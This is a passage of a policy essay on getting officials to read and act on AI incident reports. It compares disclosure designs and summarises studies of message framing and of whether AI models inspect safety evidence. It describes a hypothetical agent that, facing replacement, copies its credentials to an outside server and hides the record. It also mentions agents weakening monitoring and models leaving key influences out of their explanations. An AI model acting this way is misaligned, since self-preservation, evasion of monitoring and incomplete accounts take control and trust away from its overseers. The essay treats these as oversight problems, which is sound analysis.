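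Alarming messages can also put people off. Loewenstein and colleagues report that frightening health warnings can backfire when they offer no immediate way to reduce the danger. In *Impact of health warning labels on snack selection*, all the warnings raised people's scores for avoidance and reactance (annoyance at pressure to change), and warnings with pictures raised them more than text alone. This is consistent with the pre-nudge study, because a pre-nudge gives people a reason to read what follows, while the snack warnings were themselves the unpleasant message.

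These experiments don't show how long any improvement lasts, and a person who feels more in control while holding a menu may not feel so a month later. The evidence from other disclosures is discouraging. After some American states required doctors to tell women with breast cancer about their options, the use of surgery that removes only the tumour rose by 6 to 13 percent, but the increase lasted just 3 to 12 months, according to Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which even a short delay or distraction between a disclosure and a decision greatly weakened the disclosure's effect. Legislators may vote on a bill months after hearing about an AI incident, by which time its effect on them may have faded.

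The calorie studies should therefore apply only partly to AI. A diner can use a calorie count immediately and benefits from it herself, whereas an official who reads about an AI incident may face months of work for other people's benefit. The most promising idea is to open each report with the actions its reader has the power to take. This would take almost no effort, although the air pollution experiment suggests it might improve officials' memory of the report more than their willingness to open it.

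### Catastrophic and concrete messages

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public of catastrophe or of harms closer to daily life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, favour warning of everyday harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

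Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to avoidance. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them or clinging to what they already believe. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

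We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because respondents could not refuse a message. A person might rank extinction last because it terrifies her, because she doesn't believe it, or because she can't see what a petition would do about it. Forced choices also show only how messages compare with each other, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages moved people to act. Messages about extinction do persuade some people. British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement on extinction, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments became more worried after reading catastrophic headlines.

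People who consider loss of control the greatest danger may object that the winning messages leave it out. A parent worried about chatbots will probably ask for age limits, and a worker worried about her job may ask for retraining, but neither measure would stop a model from deceiving its testers. A campaign could attract a great deal of attention and produce only laws that do nothing about the danger its organisers fear most. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that mobilising people around everyday concerns will create demand for broader measures to reduce AI risk. Such demand may arise for measures that serve several purposes, such as independent testing and incident reports, but the survey did not test this.

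Their focus groups reveal another problem with jobs, the most popular theme. People cared deeply about the issue but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Such a message can therefore get people's attention and still lead them to take a course instead of writing to their representative.

The survey's messages differed in subject as well as concreteness, so it can't show how much concreteness itself matters. Extinction is abstract, but loss of control can be described concretely. For example, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring on particular days, in ways that engineers could describe. Reports of such incidents might be as vivid as the messages about children while covering the subject that critics fear people will neglect. A fair test would compare a report of one such incident with an equally specific story about a lost job.

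### One incident report, delivered in four ways

Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI agent to plan repairs. After learning that a newer version will replace it, the agent copies its login details to an outside server and deletes the record. An engineer finds the copy 11 days later. Nobody loses power. On page 31 of a 40-page report, the developer discloses that it has found the same behaviour at three of its 200 other customers and does not know the cause.

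The head of grid security at the energy ministry could order electricity companies to restrict what such agents can access. But a year ago she persuaded those companies to adopt the agents, so she has a reason not to want this report.

If the developer only has to publish the report on a website, she can avoid reading it without consequence, because nobody will know whether she has seen it. The public can avoid it just as easily. But publication lets any outsider read page 31, including people who do not share her reasons for looking away. A graduate student might find it and call a newspaper. The developer might expect such a call and restrict its agents' access before publishing. If neither happens, the report will go unread.

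A second option is to send a one-page summary to her and two other named officials. The summary would begin with the three other customers and the decision she has to make. She could no longer claim that the report was too long, and a receipt would show that she got it. She could still leave it unopened, or let her staff know that she prefers not to receive such summaries. Teichman, Talley and colleagues note in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance* that people in charge sometimes arrange to be uninformed so that they can later deny responsibility. The summary makes this harder, but she will face consequences for her ignorance only if something goes badly wrong and an inquiry finds the receipt.

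Under a third design, she must reply in public within, for example, 60 days, stating what she will do about the agents' access and why. This extends the duty to answer public comments to incident reports. It also applies one of the remedies that Teichman and colleagues list for harmful ignorance, obliging decision-makers to use certain information. She can no longer avoid the report silently, but she can have an assistant write that the ministry takes the matter seriously and is monitoring developments.

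An invented example shows how much depends on whether she can get away with that. Suppose acting on the report would cause her 5 units of trouble with the industry and her colleagues. If she does nothing, there is a 4 percent chance of a disaster for which an inquiry would blame her, causing her 50 units of trouble.

| What she does | Immediate cost | Expected blame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the report | 5 | 0 | 5 |
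| Ignores a named summary | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Misses a public deadline | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Sends a vague public reply | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The named summary doesn't change her decision, because she would rather risk a small chance of blame than face a certain quarrel. The deadline does change it, but only until she realises she can reply vaguely. She would act only if a vague reply immediately left her more than 3 units worse off. One way to increase that penalty is for someone outside the ministry to publish a judgement on whether she answered the question.

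Somebody also has to draw attention to missing replies. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research on films that studios release without showing them to critics first, usually because they expect bad reviews. These films initially do better than films that critics have seen and disliked, even though the lack of reviews ought to make audiences suspicious. People seldom notice what is absent, so a website that merely lacks a reply would put little pressure on the person who owes it. A list of overdue replies, with names and dates, would put much more pressure on that person.

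The fourth design sends the full report to a small expert body, which has to brief the legislature's energy committee every three months. The experts can understand page 31 without help. They may also have reports from two other developers whose agents did something similar, a pattern that no single report would reveal. Committee members could still misread or forget the briefing, or skip it and be recorded as absent. The experts could also avoid the issue if they depend on developers for information, perhaps by putting the incident near the end of a long presentation. And a legislature that tires of the briefings can close the expert body, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

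| Design | Who can still avoid the report | What avoiding it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Everyone | Nothing |
| Summary to named officials | The officials | Blame, if harm follows and someone checks |
| Public reply by a deadline | Officials who send a vague answer | Criticism, if someone judges the answers |
| Expert body that briefs legislators | Legislators, and experts who soften the message | A record of absence for legislators, usually nothing for experts |

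The designs fail in different ways, so a government would do better to combine them than to pick one. The expert body could write the one-page summary, the head of grid security could be required to answer it in public, and a website could carry the report, the summary and the answer. If the experts played down the danger, outsiders could still find page 31 of the report. Some details would sometimes have to be left out for security, since a public account of how an agent got past its controls could help attackers. Where incident reports are confidential, as in California and the European Union, the honesty of the people who receive them matters much more.

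A public reply also takes time, so officials could not answer every report. If the ministry received 400 reports a year and each answer took two days, the work would occupy nearly four full-time staff. The expert body could instead choose the 20 most serious for a reply, but it would then decide which reports officials can safely ignore.

### When an AI model does the reading

An official could have an AI model read all 400 reports and tell her which ones matter. Boredom would not stop the model partway through a report, but it might not open the report at all. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models inspect safety evidence in 900 scenarios. A model had to decide whether to launch an AI system in a field such as health care or cybersecurity, and could first inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful launch earned 100 points,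 a failure lost 150 and a cancelled launch earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence took away no points in some scenarios and up to 60 in others.

In a further experiment on 50 of the more revealing scenarios, Tafveez separated the burden of looking at the evidence from the duties that might come with knowing what it showed. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected the evidence.

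| Model | Main test | Free, no duty | Costs 60 points, no duty | Free, but a finding brings duties and may cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% | 40% |

For most of the models, the burden of inspecting mattered more than what they might find. They inspected when it was no burden and often skipped it when the burden was high. Only o3 was much less willing to inspect when a finding could cancel the launch. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix any problem, o3 inspected 86 percent of the time, so it seems to have been protecting its points more than escaping an obligation. When the burden was high, mentioning a duty made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 inspect more often, perhaps because inspection then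 seemed like part of the procedure.

Skipping an inspection that uses many points can be sensible. If a problem is present with probability p and would certainly ruin the launch, inspecting first saves the model 150 × p points on average, so a 60-point inspection is worthwhile only if p is above 40 percent. The models should therefore have responded strongly to probability, at least for serious problems. But raising the stated probability from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by no more than 21 percentage points in any model. Severity had a much greater effect. o3 inspected 15 percent of the time when past problems had been negligible and 89 percent when they had been severe.

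An AI reader with these habits might overlook the grid report. Nobody lost power, so a short description could make the incident seem minor, and someone has to pay for the computing time to read 40 pages. Wording could matter too. In borderline cases, telling a model that a safety report might exist, instead of offering it many background records, changed between 48 and 80 percent of decisions from skipping to looking. The models mentioned this change in only 20 to 68 percent of their explanations, so an official could not rely on a model's explanation of why it left something unread.

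The scenarios were artificial, and each told the model that evidence was available and what it would cost. A model reading for a ministry would also have to notice when a report left something out. Newer models may do better or worse. A ministry could test this by mixing old reports of known importance in with new ones and counting how many of the old ones the model flags. It should also use models from more than one company, because otherwise a developer's model might be judging reports about its own failures.

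An AI reader also gives the official a new way to avoid information. She can tell it to show her only incidents that caused injury or loss, which would exclude the grid report, and nobody would need to know that she had feared what was in it. The expert body could easily check her instructions, though, if the ministry had to keep them and share them. The body could also receive everything the model flagged, so that at least one person who had not promoted the agents a year earlier would see a summary of page 31.
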